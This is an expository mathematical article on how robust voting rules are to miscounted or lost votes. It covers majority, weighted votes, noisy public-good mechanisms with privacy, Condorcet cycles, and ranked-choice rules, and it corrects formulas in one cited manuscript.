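Majority is nearly the most robust low-influence rule and nearly the least robust weighted vote because the two families overlap only near it. At δ = 1%, the chance that errors change the decision under a balanced weighted vote is lowest, at 1%, when one voter holds more than half the total weight. It rises to about 6.4% for other weightings if the restated conjecture is true, and to no more than 8.0% by Peres's argument. For balanced low-influence rules in large electorates, the chance ranges from about 6.4% to almost 50%, which recursive majority of three approaches.

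A weighted vote in which no voter has much influence belongs to both families, and its noise sensitivity is also about 6.4%. A rule can have a lower sensitivity only if it concentrates weight on a few voters, and a higher one only if it isn't a weighted vote.

Among low-influence rules, only weighted majorities resist errors nearly as well as simple majority. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) proves that any balanced low-influence rule whose stability is close to the maximum must agree with some weighted majority on nearly all profiles. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) proves a sharper estimate of how close this agreement must be. A planner who must keep all influences small can therefore adjust the weights a little with almost no loss of robustness, but a substantially different rule will be more sensitive to errors.

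### Lost votes

Votes can also go missing, and officials may know which ones. In the erasure model, each vote independently survives with probability p and is otherwise blank. Officials announce whichever decision is more likely given the surviving votes, treating the missing votes as fair coin tosses.

Let z be the list of votes with 0 in place of each missing one. Putting z into the rule's polynomial gives f(z), the average decision over all ways of filling in the blanks. The sign of f(z) is the officials' best guess at the true decision, and the guess is more reliable when |f(z)| is larger. The probability that they announce the true decision is (1 + Φ)/2, where Φ is the average of |f(z)|.

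If one voter decides, Φ is p, because officials know the decision when that vote survives and must guess when it doesn't. For majority in a large electorate, Φ approaches (2/π) arcsin √p, which is larger than p exactly when p is below one half. Majority is therefore better when most votes are lost. When p is 40%, officials announce the true decision 71.8% of the time under majority and 70% under a single decider.

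Which rule does better depends on whether we know which votes are missing. If a faulty machine replaced the missing 60% with coin tosses and nobody knew which votes were genuine, the result would be ordinary noise with δ = 30%. The majority result would then be right only 63.1% of the time, while the single decider's result would still be right 70% of the time.

At realistic rates of loss, a single decider remains more robust than majority vote. If 1% of ballots in a large election disappear, a majority vote among the rest gives the wrong result 3.2% of the time, half as often as if 1% were miscounted. With a single decider, the result is wrong 0.5% of the time. Ryan O'Donnell and John Wright proved in 2012 that no balanced rule beats a single decider when more than half the votes survive. They conjectured that majority is best for every odd number of voters when fewer than half survive.

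Ivanisvili and Xie (2025) refuted the conjecture in *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures*. They asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to look for counterexamples to problems in a public list of open problems. It found a rule for five voters by numerical search, which they then checked by hand. With 40% of votes surviving, Φ is 0.43024 for the new rule and 0.42904 for majority, so the chance of announcing the true decision is 71.51% under the new rule and 71.45% under majority. The rule is the same 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 vote that refuted the other conjecture, except that the voters are renumbered and some of their votes are reversed.

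Kamath and colleagues explain the coincidence. When a share p of votes survives, Gopi's rule exceeds majority in Φ by the same amount as it exceeds majority in noise sensitivity at flip probability δ = p. With five voters, the weighted rule is therefore better than majority when between 27.6% and 50% of votes survive. The conjecture is true for three voters, but it fails for every odd n from five up because the last column of the table above also applies with p in place of δ.

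Ivanisvili and Xie proved that for any fixed odd n, majority is still the best balanced rule when p is close enough to zero. Kamath and colleagues show that p < 2/((n + 2)(n − 1)) is close enough. For 101 voters, that means losing all but about 0.02% of the votes, so usually no votes would be left to count. Kamath and colleagues also propose a weaker conjecture, that no balanced rule with an odd number of voters has Φ above (2/π) arcsin √p when p is below one half. This bound is already known to hold for low-influence rules, up to a vanishing error.

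### Matching the rule to the requirement

The best rule for resisting miscounted votes depends first on how often it should return yes under uniform voting, then on whether a few people may hold most of the power, and finally on whether a minority may ever outvote a majority. The table gives the best rule for several combinations and the chance that errors change its decision at δ = 1%.

| Requirement | Best rule | NS at δ = 1% |
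|---|---|---|
| None | A constant decision | 0 |
| Both outcomes equally likely | One voter decides | 1.0% |
| The same, with an equal chance of deciding for everyone and a lottery allowed | A voter drawn by lot decides | 1.0% |
| Seven members with equal roles, options treated alike, monotone | Unanimous team | 1.9% |
| Seven members, and the side with more votes must win | Majority | 2.1% |
| Large electorate, both outcomes equally likely, small influences | Majority (best up to a vanishing error) | 6.4% |
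| Large electorate, a yes 25% of the time, small influences | Threshold slightly above half (best up to a vanishing error) | 5.1% |

For a committee of another size, one can use the exact methods described earlier to compare the candidate rules at the expected error rate. The ranking can change with the error rate; for example, the team rule loses its advantage at 10.3%. If the side with more votes must always win, majority is the only possible rule for an odd number of voters, and the only way to reduce wrong results is to count more accurately.

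## Designing a public decision when reports are noisy

In the voting problems so far, errors were accidental and the designer could choose only the voting rule. A planner deciding whether to build a park can also charge people according to what they report, and may even want random errors in the reports because they protect privacy. Pourbabaee and Echenique analysed this problem in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025, with noise sensitivity as one of the quantities the planner cares about.

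In the model, each of n people places either a high value (+1) or a low value (−1) on the park, with equal probability. Everyone reports a value to an intermediary, who flips each report with probability δ before passing it on. Anyone whose report leaks can then claim that it was flipped. The same mathematics describes people who communicate badly with the planner, though a small δ suits that interpretation and a large δ suits the privacy one. People may also misjudge their own preferences, which changes the model and is discussed separately below.

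The planner has three reasons to want a low noise sensitivity. First, citizens will be surprised by a decision that their true reports would not have produced, and the planner will lose credibility. Second, a changed decision changes the benefit to society. Third, more privacy means more flips, and NS(δ) measures how likely the flips at each level of privacy are to change the decision.

### Payments, truthful reports and participation

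Let f be 1 if the planner builds the park and 0 otherwise. A person of type xᵢ who pays tᵢ receives the utility

uᵢ = f × (b + xᵢ)/2 − tᵢ.

The number b lies between 0 and 1 and measures how favourable people are to the park in general. At b = 1, the park is worth 1 to a high-value person and nothing to a low-value person, so building is always efficient. At b = 0, the two values are +1/2 and −1/2, and building is efficient only if high-value people are in the majority. The model has no separate construction cost.

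The planner announces the rule and the payments in advance, and both depend on the recorded reports. Each person knows their own type but only the probabilities of everyone else's. Let D be the increase in the chance that the planner builds when one person's record is high instead of low. For a monotone rule, D is that person's influence.

People report truthfully if a high record costs, on average, between D(b − 1)/2 and D(b + 1)/2 more than a low one. Outside that range, one of the two types would gain by posing as the other. The flip probability δ does not appear in this condition because lying changes the chance of a high record from 1 − δ to δ, or the reverse, so noise multiplies the lie's effects on the decision and on the payment by the same factor, 1 − 2δ. Suitable payments exist whenever D is not negative for anyone, which is true of every threshold rule.

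Getting people to take part is harder, and it does depend on δ. Suppose 10,000 people decide by majority and b = 1, so D is about 0.008. Without noise, the planner can charge 0.008 for a high record and nothing for a low one. If the planner keeps these prices and flips 10% of the reports, a low-value person pays 0.008 one time in ten for a park worth nothing to them, so they would rather stay out. The planner therefore has to pay δD, or 0.0008, to everyone with a low record. That payment would tempt high-value people to report low, so the charge for a high record has to fall to (1 − δ)D, or 0.0072. Low-value people now break even on average. Payments that people accept at one noise level are also acceptable at any lower level, but may not be at a higher one.

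### What the planner can collect

Half of the records are high and half are low, so in this example the planner collects (1/2 − δ)D per person on average. For any monotone rule at b = 1, the largest possible expected revenue is

revenue = (1 − 2δ) × E[f(x)(x₁ + ... + xₙ)] = (1/2 − δ) × (sum of the influences).

Majority also raises the most money, because it has the largest sum of influences. In a large population, it raises about 0.4(1 − 2δ)√n. For 10,000 people and δ = 10%, that is 31.9 units in total, or about 0.003 units each. The amount is small because people will pay only for the effect of their own report, which rarely changes the decision.

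Noise reduces revenue in proportion to δ, while majority's noise sensitivity grows like √δ. At δ = 1%, the planner loses 2% of the revenue, but 6.4% of decisions change. Each payment depends on one person's record, so the loss is proportional to the number of flips. Revenue depends only on the coefficients of single votes in the rule's polynomial, and noise multiplies each of these by 1 − 2δ. Noise sensitivity also depends on the products of many votes, which lose their correlation much faster.

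For b below 1, low-value people are worse off with the park, and the planner must compensate them. High-value people could claim the same compensation by reporting low, so in effect the planner pays it to everyone:

revenue = (1 − 2δ) × E[f(x)(x₁ + ... + xₙ)] − n × (1 − b)/2 × E[f].

In their 2024 manuscript, Pourbabaee and Echenique print the last term without the factor n, although their proof derives that term as a payment per person. Omitting the n makes the term negligible in a large population, and the results below would then hold for every b. But the compensation grows like n, while the other term grows at most like √n. In the example with 10,000 people and δ = 10%, the most that any rule can raise drops from 31.9 at b = 1 to about 13 at b = 0.99, and to less than a hundred-millionth of a unit at b = 0.9, because the planner can then afford to build only after an almost impossible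 landslide.

Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Awan (2026), in *Public Good Provision under Locally Private Signals*, find the same pattern in a model with more general valuations. Maximum revenue grows in proportion to n if the lowest possible valuation is positive, grows in proportion to √n if it is zero, and becomes exponentially small if it is negative. The two theorems that follow are therefore about the case b = 1, where low-value people are indifferent to the park.

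### Trading revenue for robustness

Suppose the planner builds when the margin, x₁ + ... + xₙ, is at least t√n. In a large population, the average of f(x) times the margin is then √n × φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. So the planner raises (1 − 2δ)√n × φ(t), which is largest at t = 0 and falls symmetrically on either side. Pourbabaee and Echenique divide the revenue target by (1 − 2δ)√n to get a normalised target r, which can't exceed φ(0), about 0.399. A threshold rule meets the target exactly if φ(t) = r. When r is below φ(0), this equation has two solutions, one above a tie and one below.

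Their first theorem states that these two thresholds have the lowest noise sensitivity of all rules that meet the revenue target, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. The proof starts from the fact that, of these rules, the upper threshold leads to building least often, because it collects its revenue from the profiles with the largest margins, and the lower threshold leads to building most often. Majority Is Stablest then gives a minimum noise sensitivity for each probability of building. That minimum is smallest at the lowest and highest probabilities the target allows, and the two thresholds attain it.

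Pourbabaee and Echenique prove the theorem only for rules that depend on the number of high reports. They justify this restriction by saying that the problem treats everyone alike, but a symmetric problem can have an asymmetric solution. For example, the search for the most robust balanced rule also treats all voters alike, yet the solution is to let one voter decide. The proof therefore leaves open whether a rule that gives people unequal roles could do better. One natural candidate, in which the planner builds whenever one particular person's record is high and otherwise follows the majority, does worse. Its revenue is about half that of majority rule, and at δ = 10% its noise sensitivity is 14.2%, compared with 10.0% for a threshold rule with the same revenue.

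The second theorem concerns surplus, which is everybody's utility plus the planner's revenue. Payments cancel out of this sum, and at b = 1 its expected value is

surplus = (n/2) × P(the planner builds) + revenue/2.

The first term is far larger than the second, so the planner should build as often as the revenue target allows. The lower threshold is therefore exactly optimal in a large enough population.

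In an example with 10,000 people, δ = 10%, b = 1 and r = 0.3, the revenue target is 0.8 × 100 × 0.3 = 24. Solving φ(t) = 0.3 gives t = ±0.755, so the thresholds are 75.5 units of margin on either side of a tie, or about 38 reports. The noise sensitivities come from the large-electorate formula for thresholds.

| Rule | High reports needed | Chance of building | Revenue | NS | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
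| Majority | 5,000 | 50% | 31.9 | 20.5% | 2,520 |
| Upper threshold | 5,038 | 23% | 24 | 15.2% | 1,140 |
| Lower threshold | 4,962 | 77% | 24 | 15.2% | 3,890 |
| Always build | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 5,000 |

If the planner gives up a quarter of the maximum revenue, the share of changed decisions falls by about a quarter. The lower threshold also raises surplus by more than half, while the upper one cuts it by more than half, so at b = 1 the planner has no reason to choose the upper threshold.

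Giving up a given amount of revenue reduces noise sensitivity more when noise is higher. Giving up 7.9 units reduces it by 5.2 percentage points at δ = 10%, but by only 3.2 points at δ = 5%.

### What the extra robustness is worth

The lower threshold reduces noise sensitivity by making the outcome easier to predict before anyone reports. Relative to its baseline 2p(1 − p), it is slightly more sensitive than majority (43.7% against 41.0%). Errors overturn the decision 9.8% of the time when the true reports call for building and 33.9% of the time when they call for not building, compared with 20.5% in either case under majority. Errors therefore change fewer decisions overall, but they more often reverse a decision that the park's opponents had won. A planner who worries about credibility should consider both effects.

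The argument from surplus has a similar weakness. Pourbabaee and Echenique define the surplus distortion as the average squared difference between the surplus from the recorded decision and the surplus from the true one. They prove that in a large population

distortion/n² ≈ (b²/4) × NS(δ).

This holds because building yields a surplus of nb/2 plus half the margin, and the margin is only of order √n. So whenever noise changes a decision, surplus changes by about nb/2, which is 5,000 in the worked example.

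But squaring the difference counts gains as losses. At b = 1 the park never hurts anyone, so an error that leads the planner to build it benefits society, and such errors are as common as those that stop it from being built. Under majority at δ = 10%, noise changes 20.5% of decisions but lowers expected surplus by only 4 units out of 2,520. Low noise sensitivity makes surplus less variable but hardly raises it. At b = 0 the right-hand side is zero for every rule, so the approximation gives no reason to expect a rule that minimises noise sensitivity to protect surplus better than any other.

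The trade-off depends on the revenue target. Without one, as Pourbabaee and Echenique point out, the planner should always build, which gives the highest surplus and a noise sensitivity of zero. In the worked case, the target of 24 reduces surplus by about 1,110 units. A compulsory fee of 0.0024 per person would raise the same 24 with the park always built. The planner can't use this fee only because, in the model, people can refuse to pay, and those who place no value on the park would do so.

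Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, starts from the established result that efficient outcomes are impossible if everyone must be willing to participate, and asks whether a planner should have to respect that condition. A club that depends on voluntary contributions must respect it. In this model, a government that can levy taxes has no reason to trade revenue for robustness once it imposes a small tax.

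### The price of privacy

Differential privacy is a standard way to measure how much a published result reveals about one person. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any result by more than e^ε. Smaller values of ε mean more privacy. For a single flipped report, the largest such ratio is (1 − δ)/δ, which gives

δ = 1/(1 + e^ε).

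Flipping reports in this way is called randomised response. Survey researchers have used it since the 1960s to ask people about sensitive subjects, and its classic version corresponds to δ = 25%. The table shows how it affects a majority decision in a large population. The revenue is calculated with b = 1.

| Privacy level ε | Flip probability δ | Majority's NS | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
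| 1 | 26.9% | 34.7% | 46% |
| 1.1 | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 20.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 14.0% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 5.2% | 99% |

At ε = 1, the recorded majority is wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. At ε = 3, it is still wrong one time in seven.

Privacy also reduces surplus when the planner has a fixed revenue target. As δ rises, each rule raises less money, so the planner has to move the lower threshold back towards one half and builds less often. The best results the planner can achieve with 10,000 people and a target of 24 are as follows.

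| δ | High reports needed | Chance of building | NS | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 | 84% | 0% | 4,230 |
| 5% | 4,955 | 82% | 9.5% | 4,090 |
| 10% | 4,962 | 77% | 15.2% | 3,890 |
| 15% | 4,972 | 71% | 21.6% | 3,560 |

At δ = 20%, even majority raises only 23.9, so the target is out of reach.

These figures assume that the planner sees every individual record. If only the final decision is published, the same flips may protect people more than ε guarantees. Evren and Vepakomma (2022), in *Effects of Privacy-Inducing Noise on Welfare and Influence of Referendum Systems*, show that the guarantee holds for the published decision under any rule, and that it is exact when one voter decides, because the decision then reveals that voter's record. They note that the bound may be loose for majority rule.

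A trusted counter can do much better than randomised response. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) studies how large the margin k must be for a private procedure to announce the right winner with high probability, where k is the number of voters who would have to change their votes to reverse the result. If each voter randomises their own report, k must provably be at least of order √n/ε, however the voters and counter exchange messages. If a trusted counter sees the true votes and randomises only the announcement, the necessary k does not grow with the number of voters.

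With two options, the counter announces either the true winner or the loser at random, with odds of e^(εk/2) to 1 in favour of the winner. When ε = 1, the general bound guarantees the right result at least 99% of the time once k reaches 13, whatever the size of the electorate. Randomised response with the same ε and a million voters needs a k of about 2,230. Under uniform voting with 10,001 voters, the counter announces the wrong winner 1.8% of the time, compared with 34.7% for randomised response. The counter's error rate falls further as the electorate grows.

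This comparison raises a problem for the park model, where an intermediary already sees everyone's true report. If people trust the intermediary with their reports, they could also trust it to count them and randomise the result. The planner would still need another way to keep individual payments private, because what a person pays depends on their report. Randomised response makes most sense if people flip their own reports and trust nobody, or if individual charges are unavoidable.

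The model also can't determine how much privacy is worthwhile, because it leaves out the benefit of privacy. People in it report truthfully at every δ, so noise only does harm by lowering revenue and surplus and changing decisions. Momot and Salikhov (2022), in *Privacy, Voting, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study a firm whose experts may vote against their true beliefs because powerful stakeholders pressure them. In such a firm, deliberately flipping some votes could remove more errors than it adds if it made experts confident enough to vote honestly.

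With more than two possible valuations, the planner must also choose the shape of the noise. Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Awan compare two common distributions, Laplace and logistic. Laplace noise leaves the planner better informed at the same scale, but in one two-point case logistic noise does so when both must meet the same formal privacy standard.

### When people misjudge their own preferences

Suppose now that messages arrive intact but people are unsure of their own values. Each person sees a signal that matches their true type with probability 1 − δ, and reports the signal. The planner's decision again depends on a noisy copy of the true types, so every rule has the same noise sensitivity as before. But the incentives differ because people now take their own uncertainty into account and no flip occurs after they report.

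At b = 1, someone with a high signal expects the park to be worth 1 − δ, and someone with a low signal expects it to be worth δ. People therefore report truthfully only if the extra charge for a high report is between δD and (1 − δ)D. This range narrows as δ rises, whereas noise in transmission left it unchanged.

Revenue changes much more. Adding up the payments over n people gives a maximum of

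revenue = (1 − 2δ) × E[f(x)(x₁ + ... + xₙ)] + n × ((b − 1)/2 + δ) × E[f].

The 2024 manuscript also omits the factor n from the last term here, and restoring it changes the conclusion for b = 1. The same two thresholds are no longer optimal, contrary to what Pourbabaee and Echenique state. With 10,000 people and δ = 10%, the planner can always build the park and charge everyone a flat fee of 0.1, which even people with a low signal are willing to pay. This raises 1,000, about thirty times the most that was possible with noise in transmission. Surplus is at its maximum of 5,000, and the noise sensitivity is zero because the decision no longer depends on the reports.

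The thresholds are still correct when b = 1 − 2δ (0.8 in the example), because a person with a low signal then expects zero value from the park. For smaller b, that person expects a loss, and revenue is almost zero in a large population.

Pourbabaee and Echenique also conclude that a society builds more often when its members know their preferences better. At b = 1, the corrected formula implies the opposite, because people who only suspect that they will get nothing from the park will pay a little, while people who are certain of it refuse to pay. To raise 24 from 10,000 people who know their values exactly, the planner can build in at most 84% of profiles. If at least 0.24% of people misjudge their values, a flat fee equal to δ raises enough, so the planner can always build.

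### Referendums without payments

Most public votes involve no individual charges, and the planner cares only about how well the decision serves the voters. Evren and Vepakomma study this case for a two-option referendum under randomised response. They define the welfare of a rule as the number of voters who agree with the decision minus the number who disagree, averaged over uniformly random votes. For a monotone rule, this equals the sum of the voters' influences. Majority has the highest welfare of all rules.

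Noise multiplies the welfare of every rule by the same factor, ρ = 1 − 2δ. This is because the decision agrees with a voter's recorded vote as often as it would agree with their true vote without noise, and the recorded vote has correlation ρ with the true one. So at every flip probability δ below one half, noise leaves the ranking of rules by welfare unchanged, and majority remains the best rule.

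This result gives the loss of surplus at b = 0, which the surplus approximation could not. Each voter then gains or loses 1/2 from the project, and expected surplus is exactly a quarter of Evren and Vepakomma's welfare for any balanced rule. Noise therefore reduces both by a fraction 2δ. At δ = 1%, noise changes 6.4% of majority decisions in a large electorate but reduces expected surplus by only 2%. Most of the changed decisions were nearly tied, so reversing them leaves almost as many voters satisfied.

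A rule that is less sensitive to noise can therefore produce lower welfare. In the committee of seven, the rule based on unanimous teams of three is more robust than majority at δ = 1%, but its welfare after noise is 1.93, compared with 2.14 for majority. Majority rule is better for a committee that wants to satisfy as many members as possible, even though errors change its decisions more often.

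Evren and Vepakomma also find that noise multiplies every voter's influence by (1 + ρ²)/2, which preserves the ranking of voters by influence. The factor is still one half at ρ = 0, when the recorded votes don't depend on the true votes. Their definition compares two recorded votes drawn separately, one for a true yes and one for a true no, and the two can differ by chance. If influence instead means how much a voter's true choice changes the probability of a yes, the factor for a monotone rule is ρ, which is zero when the true votes have no effect. Both definitions rank voters in the same order.

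Accuracy is 1 − NS(δ), the probability that noise leaves the decision unchanged. Under a unanimity requirement, it approaches 100% as voters are added, however strong the noise, because the rule nearly always returns no. With ten voters and ε = 1, accuracy is 99.8%, but when all ten truly favor yes, the rule returns yes only 4.4% of the time.

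## Measuring it when there are three or more options

With more than two options, a vote is either a choice of one option or a ranking of all of them, and an error can turn it into any of several wrong votes. Noise sensitivity is still the probability that f(x) differs from f(y), but f now returns one of k options. Uniform voting means that all k choices, or all k! rankings, are equally likely. A rule is balanced if each option wins with probability 1/k. Its baseline is then 1 − 1/k, or 66.7% for three options.

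### What counts as an error

Suppose an error affects each ballot independently with probability ε. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) replaces the affected ballot with a random ranking, which may be the original one, and mentions swapping two randomly chosen candidates as an alternative. *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) swaps two adjacent candidates in the ranking. For three candidates and uniformly random rankings, these errors have the following effects.

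| Effect of the error | Chance that a ballot's first choice changes | Chance that a given pair is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A random ranking replaces the ballot | 2ε/3 | ε/2 |
| Two random candidates swap places | 2ε/3 | 5ε/9 |
| Two adjacent candidates swap places | ε/2 | ε/3 |

The last column is the flip probability δ for a vote between any two candidates, so the earlier formulas apply to that vote. With k candidates, redrawing the ballot still gives δ = ε/2. An adjacent swap reverses only one of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so δ is 2ε/(k(k − 1)), or ε/45 for ten candidates.

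Procaccia and colleagues study adjacent swaps because, when a computer stores each ranking as one bit per pair of candidates, these are the only single-bit errors it can't detect. For example, if a voter ranks a above b above c and the bit for a and c flips, the stored ballot puts a over b, b over c and c over a. No ranking does that, so the computer can detect the error.

### Condorcet cycles

An electorate's majority preferences can also be circular, even if every ballot is a proper ranking. In Condorcet's 1785 example, three voters rank the options abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If a two-option rule f decides each pair, the probability of such a cycle depends only on f's noise sensitivity at one flip probability.

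Mossel codes each ranking as three answers: x is +1 if the voter prefers a to b, y is +1 if b to c, and z is +1 if c to a. The six rankings give every combination of signs except the two in which all three agree. A cycle occurs when f(x), f(y) and f(z) are equal. The expression

[1 + f(x)f(y) + f(y)f(z) + f(z)f(x)] / 4

is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. When all rankings are equally likely, the three products have the same average, so

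P(cycle) = ¼(1 + 3E[f(x)f(y)]).

A voter's first two answers agree in only two of the six rankings. Now reverse the second question and ask whether the voter prefers c to b. The answer is −y, and it differs from x in two of the six rankings, so −y is a noisy copy of x with flip probability 1/3. If f treats the two options alike, f(−y) = −f(y), and the average of f(x)f(y) is −(1 − 2NS(1/3)). Substituting this gives

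P(cycle) = (3/2)NS(1/3) − 1/2.

The 1/3 appears even when every vote is recorded correctly, because the formula compares voters' true answers to two different questions. A voter who prefers a to b probably ranks b low, and so prefers c to b with probability 2/3. The answers about c and b therefore look like the answers about a and b with a third flipped at random. *Noise sensitivity and Social Chaos* (Gubinelli, 2011) gives the same formula, but its 1/3 is the correlation ρ, not the flip probability δ. Since ρ = 1 − 2δ, the two are equal only when δ = 1/3.

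| Rule for each pair | NS(1/3) | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One voter decides | 33.3% | 0% |
| Majority of three | 37.0% | 5.6% |
| Majority of seven | 38.3% | 7.5% |
| Unanimous team, seven members | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Majority, large electorate | 39.2% | 8.8% |
| Majority of many large districts | 43.1% | 14.6% |
| Noise-sensitive rules, in the limit | 50% | 25% |

For three voters, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, which confirms the figure. The large-electorate figure comes from Sheppard's formula, and Mossel traces the calculation to Guilbaud in 1952. The unanimous-team rule is less sensitive to rare errors than majority, but it produces more cycles because it is more sensitive at δ = 1/3.

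The formula also gives a short proof of Arrow's impossibility theorem for rules that treat the options alike. Among balanced rules, the minimum of NS(δ) is δ, and only a rule that always follows or always opposes one voter reaches it. Any other rule therefore produces a cycle on some profile. O'Donnell describes a stronger version by Kalai, in which a rule that produces cycles with probability at most η must match one voter, or that voter's opposite, on all but an O(η) fraction of profiles. If every voter's influence must be small, Majority Is Stablest implies that the lowest possible chance of a cycle is 8.8%, up to a vanishing error.

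### When every collective preference is equally likely

Three pairwise decisions can form eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. When the chance of a cycle approaches 25%, symmetry makes all eight equally likely in the limit, a condition called social chaos. Kalai (2010), in *Noise sensitivity and chaos in social choice theory*, identifies a class of monotone rules that treat the options alike and under which every pattern of collective preference becomes equally likely. Under these rules, randomly changing the preferences of any fixed small share of voters makes the new collective preferences uncorrelated with the old ones.

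Gubinelli proves that, for three options, social chaos is equivalent to noise sensitivity. A rule that treats the options alike has no weight on products of an even number of votes. Writing Wₖ for the total weight on products of k votes,

P(cycle) = ¼ − ¼(W₁ + W₃/9 + W₅/81 + ...).

No term in the bracket is negative, so the probability approaches 25% only if every Wₖ approaches zero, which is the condition for a noise-sensitive sequence.

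A chaotic rule is less likely to produce a consistent ranking when there are more options. With four options, only 24 of the 64 possible patterns of pairwise results are rankings, so the chance is 37.5%. With ten options, it is about one in ten million. The chance that some option beats all the others also falls. With k options it is k/2^(k−1), which is 50% for four options and about 2% for ten.

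Kalai's class includes majority voting with many levels. Under recursive majority of three, the chance of a cycle is 10.1% with nine voters, 18.6% with 243 and 23.5% with 59,049. Gubinelli sketches a chaotic rule with only two levels, in which a community counts for one side only if its vote is very lopsided. As the electorate grows, the required margin rises so that the share of communities that count shrinks toward zero, which discards most of the information in the votes. More generally, if no voter has more than a fixed multiple of anyone else's influence, a rule is chaotic exactly when the sum of influences becomes negligible compared with √n. Under majority, that sum stays near 0.8√n.

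### Electing one winner from several candidates

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. The Plurality Is Stablest conjecture, which Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell proposed in 2005, extends Majority Is Stablest to three or more candidates. It states that, up to a vanishing error, no rule changes its winner less often than plurality if votes are uniform and independent, each voter has a small influence, and every candidate is equally likely to win.

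Mathematicians have proved only parts of this conjecture. Heilman and Alex Tarter showed that the best rule depends on at most k − 1 weighted totals of the votes, which greatly narrows the search. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) proves the three-candidate case for correlations between −1/43 and 1/10. At the positive correlations in that range, errors redraw more than 90% of the ballots, so the result doesn't apply to any plausible election. Heilman's *On the Propeller Conjecture* (2026) reports that the geometric form of the three-candidate conjecture is now verified for a majority of correlation values, while the cases with four or more candidates remain open. Heilman's 2020 survey reported a proof for rare errors, which matter most in elections, but his 2022 article doesn't list it among the known cases.

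With two candidates, threshold rules remain the most stable even when one candidate is more likely to win. The corresponding statement for three or more candidates is false, so the conjecture needs the requirement of equal chances. The conjecture also matters in computer science. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) completes an approach that had depended on it. Assuming the unproved Unique Games Conjecture, the paper shows that Frieze and Jerrum's 1997 algorithm for splitting a network into three groups has the best possible guarantee among efficient algorithms.

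Plurality's own noise sensitivity is easier to calculate. For three candidates and a large electorate, the normal approximation gives

NS → 2/3 − 3(a + b)(π + a − b)/(4π²),

where a = arcsin ρ, b = arcsin(ρ/2) and ρ = 1 − ε. At ε = 1% this is 6.7%, about one and a half times the 4.5% for a two-candidate majority with the same share of ballots redrawn. The reason is that any of three pairs of candidates can be nearly tied, but a near-tie matters only if the third candidate is behind, which is true half the time.

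Plurality counts only first choices, and it can elect a candidate who would lose to each of the others head-to-head. Heilman therefore considers ranked ballots and excludes rules that can elect such a candidate. He conjectures that the Borda count is the most stable of the remaining rules. With k candidates, it gives k − 1 points for a first place, k − 2 for a second, and so on down to zero for last.

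Heilman proves that this follows from Plurality is Stablest at the same error rate. In a large electorate, rescaled plurality totals and rescaled Borda totals have the same normal limit, so redrawing ballots changes the winner equally often under both rules. If plurality is the best of all rules, Borda must therefore be the best of the restricted group. He does not propose a best rule for the case where a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head must win.

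He also simulated several rules. Kemeny–Young chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Ranked pairs accepts pairwise majorities from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Copeland elects whoever wins the most pairwise contests.

| Rule | 3 candidates, ε = 1% | 3 candidates, ε = 10% | 4 candidates, ε = 1% |
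|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% |
| Kemeny–Young | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% |
| Ranked pairs | 9.6% | 24.3% | not given |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

Heilman had expected instant runoff to do best among the rules that meet his condition, but Borda did better. The last two rows need caution. When three candidates form a cycle, each wins one pairwise contest, so Copeland produces a three-way tie. This happens in about 8.8% of profiles. If the program breaks the tie with a new random draw for each count, the result changes in two thirds of those cases even when no ballot changes. Under that assumption, a rough calculation puts the chance of a changed result at about 12% when ε = 1%, close to the simulated figure. Using the same draw for both counts lowers it to about 7.5%. Ranked pairs and Kemeny–Young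 elect the same winner from three candidates except in ties, so the gap between them must also come from the simulation.

### The worst profile instead of the average

Procaccia and colleagues fix a profile, choose a voter at random, and swap a random adjacent pair on that voter's ballot. The robustness of the profile is the probability that the winner stays the same, and the robustness of the rule is the lowest value over all profiles, rather than the average. The table gives their bounds for m candidates.

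| Rule | Robustness to one swap | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality; veto | between (m − 2)/(m − 1) and (m − 1)/m | 88.9% to 90% |
| Bucklin | at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) | at least 88.9% |
| Plurality with runoff | at least (m − 5/2)/(m − 1) | at least 83.3% |
| Copeland; maximin | at most 1/(m − 1) | at most 11.1% |
| Borda | at most 1/m | at most 10% |

Under veto, each ballot counts only against its last-placed candidate. Bucklin elects the candidate who is in the top k places on a majority of ballots for the smallest k. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is best. The upper bounds come from particular tied profiles, which exist only for certain numbers of voters (an even number for Copeland, a multiple of m for Borda).

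Plurality does well because only one of the m − 1 possible swaps of adjacent candidates on a ballot affects first place. Under Borda, every swap changes two candidates' scores. If the voters' rankings rotate through the candidates so that all are tied, any swap that promotes someone other than the tie-break winner elects that candidate. For several independent swaps, a rule's robustness is at least its one-swap robustness raised to the power of the number of swaps, so with ten candidates and ten swaps, plurality keeps its winner at least about 31% of the time.

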